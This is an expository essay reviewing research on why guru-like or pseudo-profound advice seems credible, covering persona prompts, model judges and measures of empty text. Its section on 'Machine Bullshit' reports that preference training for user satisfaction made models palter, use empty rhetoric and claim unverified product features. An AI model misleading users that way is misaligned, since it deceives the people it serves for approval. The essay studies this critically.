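Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, tested how much a statement's credibility depends on the authority it is attributed to. They used the New Age Bullshit Generator to make two three-sentence statements and showed both to 10,195 people in 24 countries. Each person saw one statement attributed to a spiritual leader and the other to a particle physicist, and the researchers varied the pairing. The spiritual leader appeared in robes against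 a purple galaxy, and the physicist appeared in an old-fashioned suit against a blackboard of equations.

People rated the credibility of each statement from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the physicist's statement 0.70 points higher than the spiritual leader's, and it scored higher in all 24 countries. The gap was smaller among more religious people. 76 percent of participants rated the physicist's statement at or above the midpoint, compared with 55 percent for the spiritual leader's. The gap was slightly larger, at 0.83 points, when the researchers used only the first statement each person saw, so it doesn't depend on people comparing the two men.

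These ratings don't necessarily show that people are gullible. The typical answer was the midpoint, which may mean "I can't tell", and participants gained nothing by being accurate. Hoogeveen and colleagues also point out that relying on the source can be sensible when a reader can't judge the claim. For example, most people accept that vaccines prevent disease without being able to check how they work.

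The experiment supports the first step of Sperber's explanation, that trust in the author affects how people judge a statement they can't understand. It doesn't test the second step, that obscurity adds to the effect, because neither man said anything clear. Testing that would require a plain and an obscure version of the same claim, both from the same authority. Hoogeveen and colleagues asked about credibility and importance, not depth, but they cite another experiment in which people rated pseudo-profound statements as more profound when they were attributed to a famous person, such as Aristotle or the Dalai Lama, than when they were unattributed.

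### Models match the speaker to the vocabulary

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave Hoogeveen's statements to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered as itself in one condition and, in the other, as a real participant whose country and answers about religion it had received. Guan compared the responses in these twelve conditions with the ratings of 301 of the original participants.

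Those 301 people gave the physicist 0.64 points more than the spiritual leader. The models gave the spiritual leader more points in ten of the twelve conditions, and the other two were close to a tie.

Guan then rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics. For example, "explore the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy" became "measure the vacuum itself as an interface between entropy and symmetry", which is just as empty. The physicist now had the higher average rating in ten conditions. The table gives the physicist's average rating minus the spiritual leader's, so a positive number means the physicist was rated higher.

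| Model | New Age wording, as itself | New Age wording, as participant | Physics wording, as itself | Physics wording, as participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −4.60 | −0.05 | +0.53 | +1.30 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.92 | −0.42 | −0.46 | +1.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.09 | −0.02 | +1.02 | +0.50 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −1.02 | −0.33 | +0.97 | +1.36 |
| GPT-5 | −0.92 | −0.84 | +0.36 | +0.33 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | −0.53 | −0.32 | 0.00 | +0.64 |

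Most of the change came from the spiritual leader, whose ratings fell in every condition, by between 0.40 and 4.60 points. The physicist's ratings never rose by more than 0.89. Guan concludes that the models were judging whether the speaker suited the vocabulary. The clearest cases are Qwen and Llama answering as themselves, which always rated the same New Age statements 1 when the physicist was the speaker and between 4 and 7 when the spiritual leader was. These ratings can't have measured whether the statements meant anything, because only the speaker changed.

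The way the question was asked may explain this. A model asked how credible a statement is could be judging whether the speaker would plausibly say it, and a physicist may seem less likely to talk about faith and empathy as an interface. People may have understood the question differently, or they may have trusted the physicist more.

Guan's comparison has several other limits. Each set held only two statements, so other wording could give a different result. When the models answered as themselves, the 301 trials in each set repeated the same four prompts, which makes the averages look better supported than they are. The people saw photographs and backgrounds, while the models received only names and descriptions. No people rated the physics wording, so they too might have marked the spiritual leader down for it. The models also had to reply with only a number, and at least four of them had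 reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum, much as in the 2023 test.

### Mysteries and river spirits

Guan's other two studies suggest that the models were not simply deferring to spiritual authority. In one, each model took the part of a real participant and rated its confidence in a religious or scientific belief from 1 to 7. It then learned that a trusted expert who shared the belief had called its cause "a mystery". On religious beliefs, people's confidence had dropped by 0.61 points on average, while the models' confidence hardly changed, with shifts between −0.25 and +0.09. On scientific beliefs, the models' confidence dropped by 1.01 to 1.58 points, compared with 1.13 for people.

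This matters for judging advice because gurus often say "it's a mystery." A model judge that accepts mystery in spiritual matters may not mark such an answer down for explaining nothing. The result is less clear when the models answered as themselves, because their confidence in the religious beliefs started low and could not fall much further.

The last study used an invented village in which two men forecast the level of a river. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The models then rated claims about other village events from 0 to 100. Five of the six models rated a natural explanation, such as a fever that starts in the goat pens, 18 to 30 points higher when it came from the better forecaster. For a spiritual explanation, such as a fever sent by the spirits of a burial ground, his support raised the rating by less than 6 points.

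In another version, the better forecaster gave a reason for his success. If he said he read a marked post in the water, Sonnet 4.5 rated his natural explanations 22.9 points higher than the other man's. If he said a river spirit guided him, the advantage fell to 7.9, although his record was the same. The advantage fell in all six models, and his spiritual explanations scored almost no higher. The models gave a spiritual speaker credit for spiritual-sounding language but otherwise rated him lower. Guan suggests that they could have learned this from text in which gurus and scientists use different words, or from later training that teaches them to treat religion with respect. Comparing base models with finished assistants would help distinguish these possibilities.

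### Easy to read and hard to understand

The guru effect seems to conflict with the finding behind typicality bias that people judge easily read text to be truer. That finding implies that people should find obscure text less believable.

The two can coexist because a sentence can be easy to read and still impossible to understand. "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" is four words in an ordinary order, and a reader gets through it in a second or two. She runs into difficulty only if she tries to say what would be different if it were false, and many readers never try. The jumbled sentence about hidden meaning is hard to read from the start, which gives the reader an immediate reason to doubt it.

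Pennycook and colleagues draw on a theory by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert that would explain why readers stop early. Gilbert proposed that people have to believe a statement, at least briefly, to understand it, and that doubting it takes extra effort. In a 1993 experiment, he and two colleagues overloaded people's attention while they read, and the readers came to believe information labeled as false. On this theory, smooth text is risky because nothing in it prompts readers to make the extra effort of doubting it.

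Because that experiment used statements with a clear meaning, it is still a hypothesis that the theory applies to meaningless ones. None of the rating experiments varied how easy a sentence was to read while keeping its meaning the same, so they can't show how much of a high rating comes from smooth wording and how much from the vocabulary or the supposed author.

### What a classifier can detect

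A model's ratings may also not reflect what it has learned about a sentence. GPT-4's response to worked examples suggests that it could recognise nonsense without marking it down. In *Mapping ‘Profundity’ in LLMs*, a student project at the University of Newcastle in Australia, Thomas looked inside a model for a difference between profound and pseudo-profound sentences.

Thomas collected 600 statements. A third were quotations from writers such as Sophocles and Proust. Another third were pseudo-profound sentences, such as "You are constantly transcending into understanding", from a program that fitted 500 words and phrases into 130 sentence templates. The rest were plain observations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write, such as "Markers dry out when caps aren't replaced".

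A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers when predicting the next token. Thomas took these lists from the last layer of the base version of Llama-3 8B and averaged them over each statement, which gave 4,096 numbers per statement. Thomas then trained a simple classifier, which combines the numbers using fixed weights, to sort the statements into their three groups. The classifier sorted 98.33 percent correctly, and its only two mistakes were on quotations.

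Thomas also compressed the 4,096 numbers into three, keeping the distances between statements as close to the originals as possible. The main axis of this map had a correlation of 0.66 with concreteness, the degree to which words refer to things people can see or touch. The quotations and the pseudo-profound sentences overlapped, while the plain observations were mostly separate from both. Thomas concludes that the model represents the style of profound text, such as its abstract vocabulary, but not profundity itself.

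The 98.33 percent doesn't show that the model detected meaning, because each group came from a different source. A classifier could succeed by learning to recognize the wording of Thomas's templates. With 200 sentences and only 130 templates, some templates must have produced more than one sentence. Unless the split kept each template's sentences together, the test set could include sentences that differed from training sentences by only a few words. The classifier made no mistakes on the pseudo-profound sentences, which is the result we would expect if it were detecting templates.

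Word frequency alone can often distinguish the quotations from the pseudo-profound sentences. Thomas measured it on a logarithmic scale, on which the quotations averaged 5.95 and the pseudo-profound sentences 5.26. The typical word in a quotation was therefore about five times as common in everyday English. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would sort about 82 percent of these statements correctly without using their meaning. Thomas acknowledges that differences in style between the sources may explain part of the separation.

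The map doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of depth, either. A third of the statements were concrete by design, so it is not surprising that concreteness was the largest difference on the map. A smaller difference in meaning could exist in the 4,096 numbers but have disappeared when Thomas reduced them to three.

A better test would keep the style the same and change only the meaning. A researcher could use the same templates to generate both sensible and meaningless sentences, or swap a few words in real quotations to make them meaningless and have people check the results. If a classifier trained on one kind of nonsense also recognised another kind with different vocabulary and grammar, that would be stronger evidence that it had learned something about meaning.

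Thomas also asked the chat version of the model to rate the similarity of 180 of the statements, in pairs, and the resulting map showed more overlap between the groups. In a summary for AMSI, the Australian mathematics institute that sponsored the project, Thomas attributes this to training with human feedback. But the base model's map came from its internal numbers, while the chat model's map came from similarity scores it wrote out, so the change of method could explain the extra overlap. Measuring both models the same way would show whether training contributed.

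## What a guru or expert persona changes

Suppose the nurse types only "I work nights on a hospital ward and a clinic has offered me a day job. Should I take it?" Adding "You are an omniscient guru" before the question makes guru-like text more likely, but the reply still can't reflect her pay, her health or her deadline, because she hasn't mentioned them.

The persona can even make the reply less useful. In the earlier example of four people asking whether to leave their jobs, general advice did better than a guess at who was asking, and a question about the person's situation could improve on both. An omniscient character has no reason to ask, so a model playing one is more likely to guess, or to give general advice in grander words that are vague enough to fit all four people.

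### The same question under three prompts

The answers below are invented, like the nurse, and no model wrote them. A plain prompt containing only her short question might lead to this:

> It depends on what matters most to you. Day work could help you sleep, but you would probably lose your night pay and have to get used to a new team. How do the pay and hours compare, and when do you have to decide?

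With the guru prompt in front of the same question, the answer might be:

> You did not come here to ask about a job. The night has taught you all it can, and the one who fears the dawn is already standing in it. Leave. What is yours will follow you.

Now suppose she uses no persona but gives her hours, pay and deadline. She adds that the charge nurse post is on days and starts in April, and that she has twice nodded off while driving home this month:

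> The charge nurse post and the clinic job are both on days, so you would lose the night bonus either way. Before any raise, they pay within about $1,500 a year of each other. The main difference is how soon you stop working nights, and that can't wait until April because you are falling asleep at the wheel. I would ask your manager today to move you to days this month, and take the clinic job if she won't confirm it by Friday.

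The guru's answer is the most certain of the three, although its writer knew no more than the writer of the plain one. The guru tells her to leave without asking what she would give up. The aphorisms are also impossible to disprove, since nothing that happened to her pay could show that what is hers had not followed her. Expressing doubt, citing sources and doing the sums would have made the answer more useful, but also less like a guru's.

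The last answer is better because of what she typed. A model with a guru prompt might also have addressed the driving if she had mentioned it.

Research cited in *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) shows that higher-ranked people tend to ask fewer questions, say "I" less and "we" more, and use fewer words like "perhaps" and "might". The study instructed its "authoritative" chatbots to adopt the same habits, none of which requires any knowledge of the subject.

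Models already express little doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3 percent of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. When a question left out something the model needed, only 27 of 471 answers noted the gap or stated an assumption before answering. Hedges were a weak but real warning of error, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 40.2 percent for unhedged answers. A persona that suppressed hedging would remove this warning without making the answers more accurate.

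### How far a character is from the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how three open models represent different characters. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and to answer the same 240 questions in each role. They then averaged the model's internal numbers over each role's answers and looked for the direction in which the roles differed most.

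Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end of this direction, and bards, ghosts, hermits and prophets were at the other. The models' default character, the Assistant, was very close to the consultants' end. The roles' positions were almost identical across the three models, with correlations above 0.92.

The researchers also shifted a model's internal numbers away from the Assistant while it was writing. With a moderate shift, the models took on their roles more fully and invented life stories. When Qwen was given the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it, but after the shift it said it was born in São Paulo. With a stronger shift, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose, even though their prompts had named practical roles. Qwen, prompted as a software debugger, wrote "I pray to the god of the code".

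A guru prompt probably moves a model towards the same end of the axis, since the prophets and hermits were there. But prompting is gentler than changing the model's internal numbers directly, so its effect may be weaker.

Some conversations move a model away from the Assistant without any persona prompt. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with other models playing the users. The models stayed close to the Assistant when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical talk about AI. Messages that revealed emotional vulnerability were among those that caused drift. A model may therefore drift more when an exhausted person asks for life advice than when someone asks for a checklist. However, the researchers measured harmful replies, not shallow ones.

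In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) studied two long conversations with Claude 3 Opus and found likely sources for its spiritual imagery in sacred texts, new religious movements, science fiction and online communities. They suggest thinking of the model as playing a character who discusses spiritual matters. This view allows for the model writing new sentences as well as copying existing ones, and it doesn't require anyone to believe what the character says about itself.

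A model can also match a character's opinions without responding to new information as that character would. When Guan's models played real survey participants, they reproduced those people's starting confidence in their beliefs, but not how that confidence changed after an expert called the cause a mystery. So a model that sounds like a Stoic philosopher may not reason like one when the nurse adds a new fact.

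### Expert personas and judged depth

The best controlled evidence is about expert personas, not guru personas. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,140 questions. Some were requests for advice, for example about chest pain that gets worse on the stairs, and others were requests for explanations, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation.

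The model answered each question under four conditions. One used no persona, and one used a general persona such as "You are an expert economist". The other two used one of 38 detailed expert personas, chosen either by a similarity search or by a second model from the search's shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing which prompt had produced them. The table shows three of the six qualities and the overall average.

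| Prompt | Expertise depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.054 | 4.390 |
| General expert | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.052 | 4.373 |
| Persona chosen by search | 3.896 | 4.514 | 3.986 | 4.349 |
| Persona chosen by search and model | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.005 | 4.382 |

Every persona condition raised judged depth and lowered clarity, and the overall score hardly changed. On the 850 advice questions, the best persona condition scored 4.403, compared with 4.376 for no persona. On the 284 conceptual questions, it scored 4.319, compared with 4.435, a drop about four times as large as the gain on advice. One persona condition scored slightly lower than no persona even on advice.

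It is harder to tell whether the extra "depth" was content or style. A persona can bring out real content. For example, a model may have learned which chest pains need an ambulance but mention them only when the prompt tells it to answer as a cardiologist. But the persona answers were also longer, with more technical terms, caveats and structure, and a model judge may score answers higher for these features. Xiao and colleagues link the gains more closely to style than to factual improvement. They didn't count the distinct claims in each answer or compare answers of equal length, so their scores can't show how much of the gain came from content.

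The caveats are also a reason not to apply these results to guru personas. Expert personas seem to have made GPT-4o mini more cautious, probably because doctors and lawyers write cautiously. A guru persona would likely make it less cautious.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) also found that personas affect presentation and knowledge differently. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6 percent without a persona to 68.0 percent with a very short expert persona and 66.3 percent with a long one. In one example, a model correctly calculated the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, although there is only one.

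Expert personas raised scores in five of eight categories on open-ended tasks, which a model judge marked out of ten. Hu and colleagues say that the science persona added no facts but produced a structure closer to what the judge expected. In another example, an email to a supervisor scored 7 without a persona and 9 with a writing persona. The higher-scoring email asked for feedback on three specific points, which is an improvement, but it also opened with "I hope this email finds you well".

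Other tests have found less harm to accuracy. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks with known correct answers. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the model and type of expert. The difference from Hu's results may come from the models or the prompts. *Principled Personas* used single lines such as "You are an expert in math", and Hu and colleagues found that shorter personas did less damage, though still some.

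Irrelevant details did more harm. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models a name or a favourite colour, which should not affect a mathematics problem, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Their measure takes the worst result among twelve names or six colours, so it overstates the effect of a typical name. Still, models this sensitive to "Your favorite color is green" may also respond unpredictably to a guru's invented name and life story. The researchers warn that an expert persona may lead users to trust a model more than its performance justifies.

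### One person's test of eight tools

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of a guru persona and a plain prompt on requests for advice. *AI for life strategy advice*, a personal test posted in 2026, comes closest. Its author, who has a PhD in philosophy, gave eight tools a description of their life and five current goals, and asked for improvements. The author scored the replies from −5 to +5, looking for new ways to see the goals rather than tips for reaching them.

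ChatGPT 5.3 scored 0 because the author had already considered its suggestions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1, or 2 when the prompt described it as a "uniquely gifted and effective teacher of wisdom". With that prompt, Claude proposed a new project based on a line in the life description about inheriting the rights to a father's books. The persona may have led the model to look beyond the stated goals, but the author had supplied the useful fact.

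The three commercial guidance products did no better than plain Claude. Auren scored −2 for quickly concluding that the author was spread too thin. Sybil, which offers spiritual guidance, scored 0 for compliments and trite optimism. Wisethinking scored 1. It first replied as the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, which didn't appeal to the author. Its ordinary chat then did notably better by asking three questions about each goal.

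The most elaborate persona was Aiden Cinnamon Tea, a retired chatbot whose makers published a long document for recreating it in other models. The document describes a companion that questions modern habits such as constant optimisation. The persona scored −2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model told the author that the goals were a defence against grief, said the author must be feeling "rage", and advised six months without setting goals. Such a diagnosis is hard to refute because any objection can be treated as more defensiveness.

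The same document scored 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest mark in the test. But the model first refused to follow it, then agreed to role-play, and gradually returned to its usual style. The conversation about wanting recognition still seemed important to the author weeks later. It isn't clear how much of the high score was due to the persona, the newer model or the extra information the author gave while talking.

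One person's ratings show that the same persona document can lead to advice the rater finds presumptuous from one model and valuable from the next. They can't show the average effect of a wisdom prompt, particularly when the rater knows which tool wrote each reply. The gain from 1 to 2 is too small to interpret, because asking the same model twice might change the score by as much. Later, the author tried GPT-5.3 with its thinking mode on and no wisdom prompt, and gave it a 3.

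The replies also differed in advisory stance, from Sybil's praise to Auren's criticism. A persona prompt can change this stance. Without one, it varies too little, according to *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026).

### A score for spiritual insight

Developers can also train a persona into a model. For *Spiritual-LLM*, Kapuriya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o match people's messages to suitable verses from the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, and write 10,729 spiritual counselling replies from the verses and their commentary. They then trained 12 smaller models on these replies and some ordinary ones.

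Three small models judged the results on a measure called "Spiritual Insight". They received a list of key teachings and a reference reply, and gave 5 points to a reply that drew deeply on several teachings, closely matched the reference and offered profound, relevant guidance. The measure therefore rewards agreement with a particular tradition, and a wise reply that used none of the listed teachings would score badly.

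Training raised Spiritual Insight scores in all 12 models, by 0.65 to 1.81 points. Scores for relevance to the person's question fell in nine of them, according to the detailed results, although the paper's text gives a slightly different count. Three human experts gave scores similar to the judges', but the experts rated only 10 samples.

The examples show how a reply can score higher for insight while becoming less relevant. One person had moved to a new city and tried clubs and events without making friends. The trained models mostly told them to see Krishna's presence everywhere, and none gave practical help with meeting people. A human expert also spoke of God, but added that friendships grow when people share their thoughts honestly and listen to others. Another person had a colleague who kept taking credit for their work. The reference reply advised giving up "anger and greed", so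 a model that suggested keeping a record of the work would have matched the reference less closely.

A familiar teaching may be a welcome reminder to a reader who shares the faith. Kapuriya and colleagues cite a review of 23 trials in which spiritually based therapies worked moderately better than standard treatment for patients with strong spiritual ties. But those trials didn't test these models, and no patients tested them either.

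### The "God prompt"

Some persona prompts are meant to give users insight into themselves. The Daily Dot's *ChatGPT users ‘gobsmacked’ over ‘God prompt’* describes one that spread through a TikTok video with more than 1.1 million views. Users tell ChatGPT to play an AI with "76.6 times the ability, knowledge, and output of GPT-4" and to uncover their hidden fears. In a second prompt, they ask which habits to drop and which to adopt.

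Many users were astonished by the results. One shared a reply that described a "tension between being extraordinary and feeling unseen", which many people would accept as a description of themselves. Others compared the replies to astrology. Some pointed out that the prompt worked poorly for people who hadn't already told ChatGPT about their lives. This suggests that the more accurate replies drew on earlier conversations, since claiming a higher ability doesn't make the model more capable.

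A user's astonishment at a reply is weak evidence that the reply is accurate. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), people found made-up predictions about their own behaviour convincing, and rated those from AI 0.66 points more valid than those from astrology. On average, they rated the predictions higher on feeling personal than on validity, and lower on usefulness. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) links positive, flattering predictions to higher ratings on all these qualities. Showing one user's "God prompt" reply to other users would reveal how much of its apparent insight was specific to the person who asked.

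### When two models talk freely

Models can also start using spiritual language without a guru prompt or a human user. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested seven models by having two copies of each exchange 60 messages, beginning with "Hello!" and with no task. Each model had five of these conversations. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, settled into meditative and symbolic language within the first half of the conversation. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

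Anthropic had earlier seen this pattern in conversations between copies of Claude, which moved towards profuse gratitude and abstract spiritual expression. It named the pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor. A likely reason is that each message becomes the input for the next, so a slightly spiritual reply raises the chance of a more spiritual one, and neither copy has a problem to bring the conversation back to. This explanation is untested, and it doesn't account for the three models that didn't show the pattern.

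Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested persona prompts on surveys of beliefs about the world. The prompt "You are a philosopher" changed few of the models' answers, while a 171-word prompt about mindfulness, emptiness and care changed more than half of their positions on one survey. The longer prompt also made models respond more safely to harmful requests, with little increase in refusals of harmless ones. The researchers didn't test whether such contemplative language improves advice.

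Someone asking for advice can interrupt this drift with a practical question. Lu and colleagues found that a model's distance from the Assistant depended mainly on the user's latest message, and that practical questions kept the model close. If an assistant starts telling the nurse about the dawn, she could ask how the clinic job would change her monthly pay.

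## What can be measured in the text itself

The nurse can test one reply by asking a practical follow-up question. A developer with a million replies needs a measure that a program can compute, or at least one that different readers apply consistently. Researchers have tried to measure how much information a text contains, how much of the text is empty or misleading, and how closely it resembles other answers to the same question.

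### What editors call "slop"

"Slop" is a popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from AI. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people from fields such as writing, linguistics and language technology to define it. The researchers sorted the features in these definitions into categories, adding categories until they found no new ones, and then merged those that overlapped. Nine people mentioned irrelevance, seven factual errors and five low information density.

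Three professional copy-editors then used the categories to mark faults in news articles, some written by people, and in models' short answers to search queries. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers so the researchers could measure their agreement. In the table, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Category | Typical fault | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Many words, little information | 0.55 |
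| Relevance | Misses the question or purpose | 0.24 |
| Factuality | False or misleading statements | 0.75 |
| Bias | One-sided, or no point of view where one is needed | 0.73 |
| Structure | Repetition and formulas | 0.15 |
| Coherence | Hard to follow | 0.51 |
| Tone | Wordy, unnatural or unsuited to the context | 0.24 |

The editors' guide illustrates irrelevance with a runner who asks how to improve a marathon time and learns that running has many health benefits.

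Two of the editors agreed almost perfectly about density (0.94), but mainly because they hardly ever marked it. The third marked it far more often and agreed much less with the other two (0.23 and 0.30). All three had at least 15 years' experience, but they differed on how empty a text must be before it counts as a fault.

They agreed even less on whether a whole text was slop, with agreement scores of 0.07 to 0.21 depending on the pair. Even so, texts in which they marked more faults were more likely to be labelled slop. All seven categories helped predict the label, and relevance, density and tone had the largest weights. In the short answers, factual errors and poor structure mattered most. Nobody has repeated the exercise with life advice, so it isn't clear which faults would matter most there.

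### Surprise per word

A program can estimate how predictable a text is by running it through a language model. If the model gives a token the probability p, the token's surprise is log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose that after "listen to your" the model gives "gut" a probability of 1/2 and "manager" a probability of 1/64. Then "gut" has 1 bit of surprise and "manager" has 6.

Entropy is the average surprise over all the tokens that could come next, weighted by their probabilities. If there are four possibilities with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is

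1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits

Shaib and colleagues used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to calculate the entropy at each token, then measured the average and how unevenly the entropy was spread across the text. They treat a high average as a sign of low information density, which is debatable, because in information theory a less predictable message carries more information.

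High surprise is hard to interpret in advice. "When the healer becomes the threshold" and "ask your manager for a day post on your own ward" are both hard to predict, the first because it makes no sense and the second because it is specific. Low surprise is a more useful warning, since stock phrases are easy to predict. It is also close to what researchers measured in studying typicality bias, so a rater with that bias would tend to reward low-surprise text.

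### Idea density, counted by hand

Idea density is the number of propositions a text expresses per word. Programs estimate it by counting verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, adjusting the count for common sequences of these words, and dividing by the total number of words. Shaib and colleagues treat a higher value as a sign of more information.

The table shows the results of a simplified version for the three answers the nurse received at the start. This version counts a verb and its helpers ("would lose") as one idea, splits "isn't" and "can't" into two words each, and leaves out the sum in brackets.

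| Answer | Verbs | Adjectives and adverbs | Prepositions and conjunctions | Words | Idea density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-profound | 5 | 2 | 5 | 30 | 12/30 = 0.40 |
| Platitudes | 11 | 3 | 9 | 48 | 23/48 = 0.48 |
| Substance | 16 | 8 | 18 | 111 | 42/111 = 0.38 |

The platitudes score highest because they consist of short clauses, each with its own verb. The third answer, the one with substance, scores lowest, partly because "$7,500", "charge nurse" and "ward" count as words but not as ideas. Counting helper verbs separately raises the scores to 0.43, 0.52 and 0.45, which puts the third answer just ahead of the first but still behind the platitudes.

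A pseudo-profound sentence can even get the maximum idea density, because the measure counts the grammatical parts that usually express ideas, whether or not those ideas make sense. All eight words in "Breathe deeply, flow inward and gently become whole" count as ideas, so its density is 1. "The clinic pays $9,000 less a year" has two ideas in seven words, a density of 0.29, although it is far more useful to someone choosing a job.

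Combining measures helps only a little. Shaib and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which texts the editors would call slop. The best one used only grammatical features, such as how deeply phrases are nested. Given one text the editors called slop and one they didn't, it would correctly identify the slop about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Because the editors agreed so little with one another, no program could match them closely.

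Current models did no better as judges, even when given the editors' full guide. The editors labelled about a third of the texts as slop. GPT-5 labelled 8 percent, and it identified only 12 percent of the texts the editors had labelled as slop. When the researchers asked it about one category at a time, it marked faults in nearly as many articles as the editors did, but mostly in different passages.

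### Empty rhetoric

A researcher can ask a judge to look for specific faults in the text instead of counting words. *Machine Bullshit* defines four. Empty rhetoric is fluent, persuasive text that offers no fact or action, such as calling the clinic job "an exciting new chapter". Paltering is misleading someone with true statements, as when a recruiter tells the nurse that the job has no night shifts but leaves out that weekend work is compulsory. Weasel words avoid commitment, as in "many nurses feel that day work may be better". An unverified claim is a confident statement without support, such as "the clinic will promote you within a year".

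OpenAI's o3-mini assigned the labels, following written definitions. To check them, the researchers had 1,200 people judge 30 replies, with ten for each combination of reply and form. People agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, scoring 0.18 for empty rhetoric and 0.03 for weasel words on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The model matched the majority on 70 percent of replies for empty rhetoric and 90 percent for unverified claims. When at least eight of the ten people agreed, the model always matched them, so the labels are most reliable for obvious cases.

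The definition of weasel words can also penalize justified uncertainty. The judge's instructions list "might" and "could" as warning signs, but "your manager might have a day post" is honest when nobody has asked her yet. An assistant could lower its score by sounding more certain than it should.

The researchers used three tests to compare small Llama models before and after preference training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In the shopping test, the assistant knew product details that the customer couldn't see. The second test, BullshitEval, contains 2,400 situations across 100 assistant roles, many of which involve selling or recommending something. The third test used political questions. The table shows the increase in replies containing each form, apparently in percentage points.

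| Form | Shopping | BullshitEval | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Paltering | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Weasel words | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
| Unverified claims | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

User satisfaction rose as well, and more than 80 percent of the trained model's shopping replies got the top rating. The much smaller increases on the other two tests suggest that the effect is larger when the situation is closer to the one used in training. The effect might be even smaller for an adviser with nothing to sell.

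Telling a model to reason step by step before it answered also increased empty rhetoric and paltering. The rise was clearest in GPT-4o mini, at 20.9 points for empty rhetoric and 11.5 for paltering. Weasel words became less common in most models. Unverified claims rose by 16.4 points in Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell in Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Most of these models date from 2024, and reasoning may affect newer ones differently.

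The researchers estimated how each form affected the value customers got from their purchases. Empty rhetoric made no meaningful difference, while paltering did the most damage after training. This makes sense because a buyer can ignore a remark about a car's "charm" but can't allow for a fault nobody mentioned. The estimate doesn't include what customers lose when empty phrases replace useful advice.

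The paper also measures indifference to truth more directly, with a Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability a model gives to a statement when asked about it directly and whether it asserts that statement to the user. The index is near 0 if the model's assertions follow its probabilities, and also if the model lies consistently, since a liar has to keep track of the truth, as Frankfurt said. It is 1 if the assertions and probabilities are unrelated. Preference training raised the index by 0.285 in the shopping test. When Llama-3-8B had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it 20.9 percent of the time before training and 84.5 percent afterwards. A reader can't calculate the index from the reply alone, because it also requires the model's separate answer about what is true.

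### Counting distinct arguments

A reply can be clear and informative and still be much the same as what everyone else gets. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by models on the same questions. The human essays were 1,039 responses to 195 debates in the *New York Times* and 448 longer responses from 61 forums in the *Boston Review*. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote 23,381 essays in total.

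A smaller Gemini model read each essay and extracted its main argument (the overall claim it defends) and a list of supporting reasons. It then judged whether each pair of main arguments within a debate substantially overlapped. On 100 pairs that two of the researchers also judged, the model agreed with each researcher 93 percent of the time.

An argument is unique if it overlaps with no other in its group. Because a large group offers more chances of a match, the researchers calculated how often an argument would be unique in a random sample of fixed size. If a group has n arguments, and one of them has d matches, its chance of being unique in a sample of m is

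C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose six colleagues advise the nurse. Three tell her to take the clinic job, and the others each suggest something different. In a sample of three, a colleague who favours the clinic appears with two of the other five. There are ten such pairs, and three of them contain nobody else who favours the clinic, so the chance is 0.3. The three colleagues with different suggestions are always unique and score 1. The group's average is (3 × 0.3 + 3 × 1) / 6 = 0.65.

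The human writers in the *New York Times* debates averaged almost the same, at 65.3 percent, while models given only the question averaged 3.4 percent. In the *Boston Review* forums, the human writers averaged 78.6 percent and the models 18.4 percent.
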